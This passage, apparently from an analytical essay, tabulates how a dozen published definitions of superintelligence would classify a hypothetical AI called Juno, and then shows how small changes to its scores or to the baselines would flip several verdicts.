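| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Every human | Ordinal, if win rates measure "significantly" | Only if 19 kinds out of 20 are "essentially all" |
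| Hardin | Every human | Ordinal | Yes |
| Suleyman | Humans in general | Interval, for "far beyond" | No, because of the last kind |
| Amodei (powerful AI) | A Nobel Prize winner | Ordinal | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Humans in general | Ordinal | Only if somebody could easily make it able to modify itself |
| Keep the Future Human | Top experts combined | Ordinal | Unclear, since it beats them at 12 kinds out of 20 |
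| Genewein and colleagues, organisation test | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Ordinal for results, ratio for time | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | A large group working with the machine | Ordinal | No |
| Chojecki | Teams of experts | Interval | No, because it never improves itself |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | The best human at each task | Ratio, for learning time | No, because it cannot learn new tasks |
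| Chalmers | The most intelligent human, and a mouse | Interval | Nobody can tell without a score for the mouse |
| AI Futures Project | The best human and the median professional | Interval | No, because it reaches 4,400 at only 12 kinds |

Small changes to the facts alter some of these answers. If the median professional scored 2,600 instead of 2,000, the AI Futures Project's threshold would fall to 3,200. Juno would then pass at 19 of the 20 kinds, exactly the 95 per cent required, without having improved. If Juno's developer instead raised its score at the last kind to 3,300, Juno would clearly meet the wording in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but it would still fail the organisation test.
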